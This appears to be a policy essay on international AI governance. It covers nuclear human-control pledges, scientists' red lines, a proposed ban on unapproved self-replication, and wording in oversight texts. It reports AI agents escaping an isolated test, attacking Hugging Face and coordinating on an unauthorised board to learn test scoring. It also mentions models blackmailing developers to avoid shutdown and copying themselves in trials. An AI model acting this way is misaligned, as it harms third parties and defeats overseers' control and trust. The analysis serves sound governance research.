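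Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin then met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The other points, as listed in News' *China, Russia, US say nuclear war cannot be won* (2026), range from UN reform to fuel supplies and do not include human control over nuclear use. The United States and China had already agreed on a sentence about this, and Russia had come close to it that spring, so adding it would have been easy. Xi had said at the White House in September that AI should be "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but he was speaking of AI in general.

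### What a human decision leaves to the machine

A president with ten minutes to respond to forty missiles would satisfy the Lima statement on human control by choosing the option at the top of her screen. A human would have made the decision, even though software had produced the warning, the three options and the recommendation. She could reject all three, but she would have almost no other information to use.

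A false alarm in September 1983 shows why human control matters in the stages before the decision. A Soviet early-warning computer reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be wrong and told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov had no power to launch missiles and only informed the people who did, so a government could replace him with software and still keep a promise that covers only the decision. The 2022 wording protects his role better, though "involvement" might only require an officer to glance at a screen.

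This doesn't mean states should keep AI out of early warning altogether. Software that recognised the sunlight would have spared Petrov the choice, and the three allies may have been thinking of such benefits when they voted against the resolution. But according to the Arms Control Association, nuclear-armed states haven't agreed on any limits to using AI in nuclear operations and aren't discussing how to apply the principle of human control.

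Supporters of the narrow promise can reply that its narrowness made it possible. *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), from The Public's Radio, reported that Sullivan called the Lima agreement an important first step. To promise more, rivals would have to agree on which warning and planning tools count, and perhaps reveal how some of their most secret systems work. The leaders promised only to keep a power that they want anyway, which makes the promise more believable than most that nobody can verify. It may also have some value in a crisis, because a government that thinks its rival's missiles might fire automatically has more reason to automate its own.

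The same argument makes the promise less impressive, because the promise rules out something neither government had announced any plan to do. A broader promise can also last. The three allies included "informing" in 2022, and the United States retained that wording after a change of president. But they were allies, and Russia and China may be less willing to accept it. The Arms Control Association wants all five NPT powers to negotiate a binding declaration on human control over nuclear use and best practices for AI in nuclear systems. Those practices could specify what a duty officer must check before a warning reaches the president.

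## Scientists' calls for red lines on uncontrollable AI

Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not software, would control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Groups of scientists want governments to go further and prohibit AI systems that could escape human control without anyone choosing to give it up. They use the term "red line" for an AI behaviour or use that governments would ban whatever its benefits.

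### The Beijing, Venice and Shanghai dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists, mainly from China and the West. The first meeting took place near Oxford in 2023. The second, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced a statement whose signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they proposed five lines:

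1. No AI system should have the ability to make copies of itself, or to improve itself, "without explicit human approval and assistance".
2. None should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
3. None should substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction.
4. None should be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four.

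The last red line protects the tests for the others, since a system that can hide its abilities will pass any of them. The fourth depends on how much damage counts as "serious", and the scientists gave no figure. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI's agents crossed that line when they attacked Hugging Face without orders in July 2026.

The scientists proposed how governments should enforce the list of red lines. Each country would register AI models and training runs above a certain size or capability. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a red line, and countries whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. The scientists also wanted developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

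Senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" when the scientists presented the proposal to them in private, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account by FAR.AI, a research group involved in the meetings. Their response did not commit the Chinese government to the proposal.

The later meetings focused more on how to make such lines work. In Venice in September 2024, the scientists called AI safety a "global public good", according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. They wanted national safety authorities to prepare for emergencies together, and developers to make a detailed case for a model's safety before releasing it. In Shanghai in July 2025, they concentrated on AI systems that deceive people and asked for red lines that outsiders could verify.

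### The Global Call and the statement on superintelligence

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to reach an international agreement, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The Beijing list had no deadline and came from a much smaller group. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the call at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, a policy organisation, manage it.

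Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported that more than 200 people, ten of them Nobel laureates, initially signed the call for red lines. The signatories later grew to more than 300 people and more than 90 organisations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, as did senior staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but their companies did not. The developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, signed as an organisation. It was one of the companies that missed the Seoul deadline for a safety framework.

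The Call doesn't endorse any particular red line. Its organisers offer examples, including a ban on systems that can't be shut down immediately if people lose meaningful control of them, and leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. This made the Call easier to sign, but it left the hardest task, agreeing on the red lines, to be done in the fifteen months before the deadline.

The organisers argue that governments can build on limits they have already accepted, but they sometimes overstate those limits. They describe a ban on delegating nuclear launch authority "or critical command-and-control decisions" as already agreed between the United States and China, but the sentence from Lima covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A related article on the OECD's AI website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, attributes a moratorium on AI that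 is incompatible with human rights to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, but the convention only requires parties to assess whether they should have one.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, from a campaign the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, is shorter and much more drastic. Its signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI notes in *Persuasion* that the signatories included Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump; and Mike Mullen, once the highest-ranking American military officer.

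The Global Call would let a company build a very capable system as long as it stayed within the red lines, whereas the superintelligence statement would prohibit building it until the two conditions were met. The statement does not specify who would decide whether they had been met.

### What scientists and UN officials asked for in 2026

Much of the concern in 2026 was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors. On 29 July, more than 1,300 AI developers and business leaders warned in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that they "could be close to automating AI research", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. They feared that AI might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. Two weeks earlier, Nobel laureates meeting in Rome had issued the *Rome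 Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), which called for "restraint in its most destabilizing applications" and for making developers liable if their models break the principles published for them.

CeSIA and The Future Society, which had avoided choosing red lines in 2025, chose one in 2026 when they and a third group urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement. Their call appeared in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published on 24 September. Four days later, Hinton, Bengio and scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic warned in a paper that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*. The paper's more immediate request was for governments to find out urgently how far companies had automated their research, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Na taką samodzielność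 AI pozwolić nie możemy. Eksperci ostrzegają*.

The Beijing formula doesn't address AI-led research very well. By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. The first red line allows a system to improve itself with "human approval and assistance", so a company could let AI lead 90% of the work and still comply if managers approved each project and helped a little. An effective limit would need another measure, such as how much of the research people still understand. Critics have also begun to name companies. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) singled out Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower progress two months before.

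Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, was one of two senior UN officials who made their own demands. On 7 September he told the Human Rights Council that AI which "escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers" to avoid being turned off "is AI that is too powerful" (Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). He named no system, but by his standard companies had already built AI that was too powerful. OpenAI's agents had escaped their testing environment in July, and several laboratories have published tests in which models blackmailed developers to avoid being turned off.

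Kumari's *UN rights chief warns unchecked AI can pose 'existential risk' to humanity* reports that Türk wanted binding rules, independent verification and "cast iron guarantees" of safety. He addressed the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains. That group is more promising than the whole UN because it is small and its members could stop a developer.

Secretary-General António Guterres asked for institutions more than prohibitions. At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, he urged governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that the framework should include common baselines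 for the most advanced systems and common methods of verifying risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Such baselines could include red lines or only set reporting standards.

### Why governments will miss the 2026 deadline

Governments will almost certainly not have an enforceable agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. Guterres's own timetable runs to November 2027, and he leaves office on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue an agreement.

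The Global Call's organisers had also hoped for two smaller results by the deadline: a General Assembly resolution that welcomed a set of red lines and invited negotiations, and a statement by ministers from willing countries launching talks on a treaty. Neither had appeared by late November. The Call's examples of red lines include a ban on autonomous weapons, but the parties discussing those weapons gave themselves until 2028 just to draft an instrument.

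In September, 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control. Campaigners did not consider this enough. *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement* (Brakel, 2026), by the Future of Life Institute's policy director, demands immediate limits on companies in response to a joint statement by heads of state, apparently the same declaration.

On 9 November President Macron announced another text, signed by seven companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Developers committed to providing ways to interrupt their models, and evaluations are to cover loss of control. The announcement had no timetable or sanctions (Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026)). The text resembles the Seoul pledge but adds the commitment on interrupting models. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to make AI a priority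 when his country chairs the G20 in 2027, which would give supporters of red lines another opportunity.

### What a ban on unapproved replication would need

The ban on copying without human approval is a good example because it should be one of the easier red lines to write. In the earlier example, an agent found a password during a test and copied itself to a rented server. A rule against this might read as follows.

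| Part of the rule | A possible version |
|---|---|
| Definition | A system starts a working copy of itself, or of a similarly capable system, on a machine that no authorised person has approved |
| Test | The system does ordinary work in a sealed network with a way out, and then specialists try to make it escape |
| Threshold | Fewer than one unapproved copy in 10,000 runs |
| Checker | A national institute, with an international body auditing its work |
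| Consequence | No release or further training until the system passes, and no sales in other member countries |

The scientists in Beijing wrote that no system should be "able" to copy itself without approval. A strict reading may already rule out models that anyone can download. Researchers at Fudan University tested one such model from Meta and one from Alibaba, and reported that Meta's made a working copy of itself in 50% of ten trials and Alibaba's in 90%, according to BGR. The paper had not been peer-reviewed. The researchers had also set the models up to try, so the results suggest that the models could copy themselves, but not that they would do so unprompted. The rule in the table covers only what a system does. This avoids banning every model that can operate a computer, but it means that somebody has to provoke the behaviour in a test.

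A red line against AI systems copying themselves without approval also needs to define "approved". Cloud software routinely starts extra copies of a program when traffic rises, without anyone approving each one. An engineer could approve fifty machines in advance, and a copy on any other machine would then be a violation. If approval has to be explicit, an instruction to "keep the service running whatever it takes" shouldn't count.

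If testers run the agent *n* times and it never makes an unapproved copy, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*, provided the runs are independent. To show a rate below one in 10,000, they therefore need about 30,000 clean runs. If customers then use the agent a million times a day, a rate just under that threshold would still mean almost 100 unapproved copies daily. Showing that the agent would make fewer than one a day would take about three million clean runs.

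These figures hold only if customers' tasks resemble the test and nobody is trying to make the system fail. The article on the OECD's website notes that attackers search hard for prompts that get round a model's safeguards, so an average failure rate is a poor guide to what the worst user can achieve. It argues that developers should have to prove in advance that a system will stay within the line, much as the operator of a nuclear plant must show that the chance of an accident is extremely low. On whether today's developers can do this, the article concludes that "probably they cannot", and it accepts that they would have to start over. A strict version of even this modest line might therefore stop companies from releasing the kind of model they now sell.

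To check compliance, the Global Call's organisers propose a treaty, national regulators that license and audit advanced systems, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Much of this doesn't exist yet. According to Lee and Hedlin in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, the main American testing agency has $15 million a year and its British counterpart nearly $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. China already requires safety tests and protection against loss of control, but it divides supervision among several ministries and has no central institute for the work.

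Fining a company after its AI has copied itself to a rented server wouldn't bring the copy back, so the main penalty has to apply earlier, when a system fails its test. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wants to require licences before development and again before release, and to make executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm. Criminal liability might make a company more careful about what it reports as well as what it builds.

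### Objections and replies

#### Vague terms

The red line on replication is clearer than most. According to the article on the OECD's website, "power seeking" is hard to define because an agent may look for more computing power only to finish a job a user gave it. The article's suggested definition covers any action that leaves a system with "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", which would seem to include downloading a useful program.

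The Global Call's organisers report that the same six areas of risk, including loss of control, came up in every workshop they held. Agreeing on rules is much harder, and The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), which covers one of those workshops, says that its specific lines "do not represent full consensus among participants".

The usual reply is that regulators can list some behaviour that is plainly acceptable and some that plainly isn't, then use individual cases to narrow the gap, as courts regularly do with words such as "reasonable". This is a good answer for replication, but for power seeking the gap may include most of what a useful agent does.

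#### Verification

Lee and Hedlin expect that binding, verifiable agreements between the United States and China will take a long time. No federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the US government, so it would have trouble verifying its own companies' compliance, let alone that of Chinese companies.

Miotti replies that advanced AI depends on an industry that is easy to watch. One company in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced chips, one in the Netherlands makes the machines needed to produce them, and the data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible from space. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on how companies develop and deploy these systems can also be independently audited.

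Each may be right about a different rule. Satellites and chip sales can show that somebody is training a very large model, which would help enforce a ban on superintelligence. They can't show whether a model copies itself, so enforcing the red line on replication requires inspectors with access to the laboratory. Miotti also accepts that within a few years, better algorithms and chips could make it possible to build superintelligence with so little equipment that it couldn't be monitored.

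#### Advantage for those who cheat

A country that obeys a limit falls behind a rival that doesn't. President Trump holds this view and rejects any international scheme to govern AI. RMF24 reported that he has refused further regulation, arguing that existing rules are sufficient and that the United States must keep its lead over China. Competing companies face the same problem. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks their incentives could make a slowdown unlikely, even though several of their leaders have asked for one (Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*).

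Miotti argues that no government gains by building something that could overpower its own security forces, and that countries in an agreement could use sanctions and export controls against one outside it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also wants a halt, offers evidence that China is worried too. According to its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a Chinese standards body wrote in September 2026 that AI's development might "exceed human anticipation and control". But the body asked only for "attention and vigilance", which falls far short of accepting inspections.

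Past weapons treaties provide evidence for both sides. The Global Call's organisers cite the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that rivals can agree on a ban during a cold war. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. The convention had no inspectors to detect this. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the organisers also cite, does have inspectors, and they have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile. The objection is therefore strong against a ban that relies on trust, but considerably weaker against one with inspections and a penalty such as losing market access.

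#### Lost benefits

The heads of Nvidia and Meta want development to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Both companies have an obvious interest, since Nvidia sells the chips and Meta builds the models, but their argument doesn't depend on it, because delaying useful AI could also delay medical treatments. Poorer countries also worry that rules written by others might shut them out. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, who hosted the November summit, supported human control but insisted that every country should be able to build and use AI on its own terms.

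Supporters of red lines reply that most useful systems would never come close to crossing one. A hospital, for example, doesn't need triage software that can copy itself to an unapproved server. This argument is persuasive for the red line on self-replication if developers can meet its standard of proof, but less so for a ban on superintelligence or a limit on automated research, because a system that speeds up AI research might also speed up medical research. Aguirre thinks controllable tools could cure diseases without the dangerous capabilities, though nobody yet knows how much slower that would be.

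#### Doubt about the risk

The Global Call warns that AI "could soon far surpass human capabilities". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI progress, wrote in *AI red lines* that he couldn't fully endorse the word "soon". He signed anyway because he thought governments had done too little about the risks.

His position is easier to defend for some lines than for others. The case for banning superintelligence depends heavily on forecasts about systems that don't exist, while the case for banning unapproved replication requires only the belief that AI agents sometimes get out of the environments engineers put them in. That belief is hard to dispute after the summer of 2026.

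## What the differences in wording reveal

The scientists' red line on self-replication covers what an AI system can do, and a regulator would apply it before the system's release. Most of the wording that governments have agreed on instead covers matters such as a decision about one person, a system already in use, or an attack. The table compares the main clauses.

| Text | Control word | Who must act | Strength of the verb | What people control | When | Escape words | Follow-up |
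|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 1.2(b), 2024 | "human agency and oversight" | AI actors | "should" | A system | Not stated | "such as"; "appropriate to the context" | Report by 2029, then at least every ten years |
| OECD, 1.4(b), 2024 | "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned" | Nobody named | "should" | A system | When it risks undue harm or misbehaves | "as appropriate" | The same |
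| UNESCO, paragraph 26, 2021 | "final human determination" | Nobody named | "should" | A decision | When someone decides | "are understood" | Members' reports |
| Council of Europe, Article 8, 2024 | "oversight" | States | "shall" | Systems in general | Whole life cycle | "adequate" | Conference of the Parties, once in force |
| Resolution 78/265, 6(k), 2024 | "human oversight" | States | "encourages" | A decision | Mostly afterwards | "where appropriate" | None on oversight |
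| Global Digital Compact, 55(d), 2024 | "robust human oversight" | States | "will promote" | A system | Whole life cycle | "promote" | Review from September 2027 |
| ASEAN Guide, 2024 | "human accountability and control" | Companies and agencies | Advice | A decision | Design to deployment | "operationally feasible or meaningful" | Voluntary adoption |
| China's Initiative, 2023 | "human control" | Developers | "should", in English | A system | "always" | None | None |
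| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "issues of control" | Governments | "resolve" to cooperate | A capability | Not stated | "as appropriate" | Later summits |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | "meaningful human oversight" | Governments, with companies | "plan to collaborate" | A capability | Not stated | "with the ambition of" | Proposals due at Paris, which adopted none |
| Seoul company pledge, 2024 | None | Companies | Voluntary promise | A capability | Before release, sometimes during training | "as appropriate"; "if at all" | Published frameworks |
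| US Political Declaration, 2023 | "appropriate care" | States' armed forces | "should" | A use of force, among other military uses | Development and use | "appropriate" | Talks among endorsing states |
| GGE report, 2026 | "control and human judgment" | People using the weapon | "need to" | A use of force | Before launch; later control left open | "directly or indirectly" | Instrument due by 2028 |
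| Lima statement, 2024 | "human control" | United States and China | "affirmed the need" | The decision to use nuclear weapons | When leaders decide | None | None |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | "human control and oversight" | States | "demands" | Nuclear command systems | Not stated | "without prejudice to national security" | Voluntary reports |

Some form of the word "appropriate" appears in six of the fifteen rows, and whoever has to act usually also decides what is appropriate.

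The strictest wording tends to have the least legal force. China's Initiative uses the word "always" but is voluntary, and the General Assembly "demands" human control over nuclear command systems but can't compel it. Under the one treaty, states "shall" have measures, but only to ensure "adequate" oversight. China's Initiative and the Lima statement contain no qualifications and no provision for follow-up. Governments have less need of qualifications when nobody will check their compliance, but two cases are weak evidence for this, and in Lima the leaders were promising to keep a power they wanted anyway.

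### Remedies, stop buttons, limits and responsibility

Clauses about decisions mostly offer a remedy to the person affected. They usually use the word "oversight", and much of the remedy comes after the mistake, as review or compensation. This is reasonable for a refused benefit, which an office can pay late, but much less useful for irreversible harm. UNESCO's demand for a final human decision is the main attempt to address such harm in advance.

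Clauses about a system tend to describe a feature it should have, and the OECD's override clause is the clearest example. An engineer could confirm that a system has a working stop button without finding out who may press it, and for most of these texts it is harder to establish who may press the button than whether it works.

In the table, only the companies' pledge limits what anyone may build. The companies promised not to develop a model if they couldn't reduce its risks enough. Governments described dangerous capabilities in some detail at Bletchley and Seoul, but no clause in the table commits them to stopping a developer.

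When governments discuss the use of force, they care most about having a person who is responsible for the attack. "Control" can then mean limits that a commander sets beforehand, even if she cannot intervene later. In China's Initiative, the same word seems to require that people can intervene at any time. A reader who applied that meaning to the GGE's report would think that governments had promised far more than they did.

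### Purpose, bargaining and drafting habits

The texts may differ simply because they address different problems. A human rights organisation is concerned with people harmed by decisions, so it writes about review, while a disarmament forum writes about attacks. This explains most of the differences between forums, as well as the override clause. The OECD proposed that clause because of the talks at Bletchley about losing control of AI, a risk that a right of appeal would not have reduced.

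But purpose can't explain changes that governments made while their purpose stayed the same. The Council of Europe was drafting a human rights treaty throughout the first half of 2023, yet the right to human review, present in January, was gone by July. The aim of the CCW's talks also stayed the same over the days when "human judgement and control" became "control and human judgment".

Bargaining explains both changes better. The committee's chair worked with the secretariat to prepare the starting text, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which still contained the right. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 7 July, followed governments' first reading of that text and no longer contained the right. Three days earlier, civil society groups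 had complained that the negotiating states were shutting them out of the drafting group's formal and informal meetings, according to *The CoE Convention on AI* by CAIDP, a group that campaigns on AI policy.

Stoyanova (2025), a legal scholar at Lund University, reviewed the available negotiating documents and concluded that the treaty's level of protection had been lowered. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* describes how the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom all pushed to limit the treaty to public bodies. All five later signed, but by October 2026 none had ratified. The Institute had doubted that the US Senate would approve any major new human rights treaty, so other governments may have weakened the text to gain the signature of a country that may never ratify it.

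The negotiation over wording is better documented for the CCW than for the OECD. Many delegations argued over the CCW's clause on control in meetings with published transcripts, while nothing published shows whether a government asked for the words "as appropriate" in the OECD's override clause.

Drafting habits probably explain subtler changes, such as the OECD's move from "human determination" to the more familiar "human agency and oversight". International organisations often borrow from each other. For example, the questions on risk that the OECD put to governments in December 2023 came from a questionnaire written for the G7. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sorts the international instruments by legal force and membership. It counts only the Council of Europe's treaty as binding and describes supplying vocabulary to national laws as one function of soft law.

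The Council of Europe's text reflects both bargaining and the habit of borrowing wording. The European Commission wanted the treaty to match the AI Act, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations*, which relays reporting by Euractiv. The AI Act has an article on human oversight, so the treaty would have one too if the Commission had fully got its way. Bargaining probably explains why the drafters instead put wording very close to the AI Act's in the explanatory report, where it binds nobody.

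Bargaining seems to best explain changes in wording within a text, and the purpose of each forum seems to best explain differences in wording between forums. However, the evidence may exaggerate the role of bargaining, because delegates leave a record when they argue about words they dislike but accept familiar phrases without comment.

### What comparative studies have found

In a 2026 mixed-methods study, Golpayegani and colleagues compared 13 documents from 2018 to 2025. Eight came from EU bodies, and the others came from the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe. A legal researcher read six of the documents and tagged each important concept by hand. The team also ran all 13 through BERTopic, a program that groups sentences with similar meanings and lists the words typical of each group. Two team members then named the groups.

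The researchers identified 75 concepts by manual reading, and 18 of them appeared in all six documents. The program found 100 topics in the EU documents and 58 in the others. Of these, 26 appeared in both sets, about a fifth of the total. Over time, the EU documents moved from ethics towards compliance and enforcement. The researchers concluded that institutions often share terms such as "trustworthy" while holding different values, a problem they call "same terminology, different values".

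That conclusion fits the table, but the study is a poor guide to human oversight. Its summary lists "Human Oversight" among the key concepts of the Framework Convention and the AI Act, but not among those of UNESCO's Recommendation or the EU's 2019 guidelines. A reader would infer that the Convention emphasizes human oversight more than the Recommendation does, although the Recommendation has a whole principle on it and the Convention does not require it. Perhaps the researcher tagged the passages on oversight by authorities. Tagging records that a text mentions a subject, but gives little indication of whether the text requires anyone to act.

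The study has other limits. Its description of the method lists the UN document among the six that the researcher tagged, but the table of results lists the Framework Convention instead. The UN document, *Governing AI for Humanity*, is a report by an advisory body, so it isn't evidence of what the General Assembly agreed. The sample contains no summit declarations or military texts, so it can't show how the meaning of "control" changes between a hospital and a battlefield.

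The researchers want institutions to build shared vocabularies that computers can process. This would help regulators who already agree on what they want, but it would help less where governments accepted a phrase because each could read it differently. Those governments would have to reopen the argument to define the phrase.

In 2025, Manheim and Homewood reviewed selected literature on supervision, much of it from management and engineering, to support their distinction between controlling a system and overseeing it. They didn't sample or count AI instruments. Their distinction is a proposal about how to use the words, so it can't be tested like a measurement, but it is useful for sorting the clauses. For example, a commander's limits on time and area are control, while the audits envisaged in Article 8 of the Framework Convention and compensation for a wrongly refused benefit are oversight.

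The distinction matters most for the Seoul ministers' safeguard of "meaningful human oversight", because Manheim and Homewood warn that passive methods, such as reviewing incidents afterwards, are "insufficient for preventing loss of control". They also aren't sure that anyone can reliably control the most advanced systems, and they want developers to justify their approach for each system and risk. They suggest a standard form that covers the risk, the timing, what people do, the conditions the method depends on and how it could fail. Few of the clauses in the table would help anyone complete the last entry, though ASEAN's warning about reviewers who rubber-stamp results is an exception.

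*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes between taking part in a system's decisions and overseeing the system, two roles that many texts conflate. A person who must approve every decision is part of the process. An overseer can intervene without taking part in every decision, and is prepared and positioned to reduce the system's risks substantially. By this definition, a nurse who confirms every triage ranking by reflex makes the final decision but provides no oversight.

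### Do human overseers catch errors?

Nearly all these texts assume that a person can notice when a system goes wrong. The evidence is mixed at best. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Working together worsened performance on tasks that involved making a decision and improved it on tasks that involved creating something.

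The result also depended on which partner was better. The combination outperformed both partners when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Suppose triage software ranks 90% of patients correctly and nurses working alone rank 80% correctly. Together they might manage 85%, because the nurses correct some of the software's mistakes but overrule it more often when it is right. If the pattern holds, human review will lower average accuracy in more and more jobs as AI improves.

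Oversight can still be justified despite this. Working with a program on a task differs somewhat from watching for its failures, and average accuracy can hide how serious the errors are. A nurse who makes ten small errors but catches the one torn artery may be worth having. A patient may also want someone who can explain the decision and answer for it. But these are separate reasons for oversight, and a government that relies on them should not also claim that a human check makes decisions more accurate unless it has measured this.

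*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws on similar evidence that overseers can miss wrong outputs, intervene badly, or add errors and biases of their own. The paper came out of a 2025 seminar of specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law, and it offers a framework, not a new experiment. It defines three levels of success. The least demanding is for the person to take over when the system fails. The next is for them to spot its errors and decide whether to override it. The most demanding is for the person and the system together to outperform either alone, which the combinations in Vaccaro's analysis did not do on average.

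The paper's test of oversight is whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which none of the follow-up in the table measures. Governments count policies, submit reports or hold another summit, and a ministry could do all three without learning how many wrongful refusals its caseworkers had caught. It could find out with fairly little effort by quietly adding a few files with known mistakes to the caseworkers' queue.

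A human check can even leave people worse off. Wilson and colleagues cite Ben Green's argument that human oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed software and avoid responsibility for the harm it causes. They also note that EU data protection law reserves some rights for decisions based "solely on automated processing". An office might therefore add a caseworker who approves everything, then tell claimants that those rights don't apply. A court might well reject that claim, but the claimant would have to take the case to court first. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar danger for the overseer, who can end up responsible for preventing harm without any real means of doing so.

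### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in an attack that lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

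The OECD's override clause fits these facts best. The agents showed "undesired behaviour" by any reading, and breaking into another company's systems is surely undue harm. Under the clause, there should have been a way to override them. But the clause doesn't address how to detect the need for an override. OpenAI discovered the attack nine days after it began, and until then its engineers would not have known to use one.

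In Manheim and Homewood's terms, the isolated environment was a control put in place beforehand, and the agents got past it. Shutting them down would have been a human control, which depends on people recognising that they have lost control. Reading the agents' messages might have revealed this. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, which one person would need about 73 eight-hour days to review at half a minute each. OpenAI could have assigned enough people to review them, or used software to flag suspicious ones, but only if somebody had known about the board.

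Other commitments apply less neatly:

- China's Initiative would have developers keep AI "always" under human control. On a literal reading, OpenAI failed to do so, but the Initiative is voluntary and the United States had no part in it.
- The Seoul ministers' description of models that get round safeguards covers the agents' escape almost exactly. The shared thresholds that might have told OpenAI when to stop never appeared.
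- The companies' pledge applies to OpenAI directly. However, it leaves each company to choose its own thresholds, and OpenAI had none for agents that act outside their instructions.
- Under the Global Digital Compact, human oversight should extend over a system's whole life cycle, which includes testing. The Compact doesn't describe what the overseers of a test should do.
- The G7's code recommends secure environments for testing. OpenAI used one that it believed was secure, so it could claim to have followed the advice.

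UNESCO's paragraph on responsibility is also relevant because, under it, states should ensure that people can trace an AI system's actions to a person or an existing legal entity. Investigators did trace the attack to OpenAI. UNESCO's paragraph on final human decisions doesn't obviously apply, since nobody was using the agents to decide a person's fate.

The Council of Europe's treaty could not help because it wasn't in force and the United States had only signed it. Even in force, it might not have covered the test, because it exempts research on systems that aren't yet available. That exemption doesn't apply if testing could interfere with human rights, so coverage could depend on whether a break-in threatened people's private data. Hugging Face's problem was an intruder, not an unfair decision, so neither the treaty's safeguards on contesting decisions nor the American-led resolution's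 examples of oversight would have helped it much.

The weapons texts don't cover this case. The agents weren't weapons in the CCW's sense, no commander launched them, and no government had chosen to use force. If a state deliberately sent similar agents against an enemy's computers, the attack would raise questions under the law of war. But the GGE's work covers systems that select and engage targets with lethal results, so it probably wouldn't cover that attack either.

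National rules may not fill the gap. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method for comparing seven countries and the EU by scoring what their policies provide on paper. It notes that an agent can take several steps and change an outside system before anyone reviews the result, and that existing policies often don't directly address who has authority over the agent, who monitors it and who can intervene. Ordinary law still applies, so Hugging Face could presumably have sued for its losses. A criminal case would be harder, because hacking offences usually require intent and no person seems to have intended the attack.
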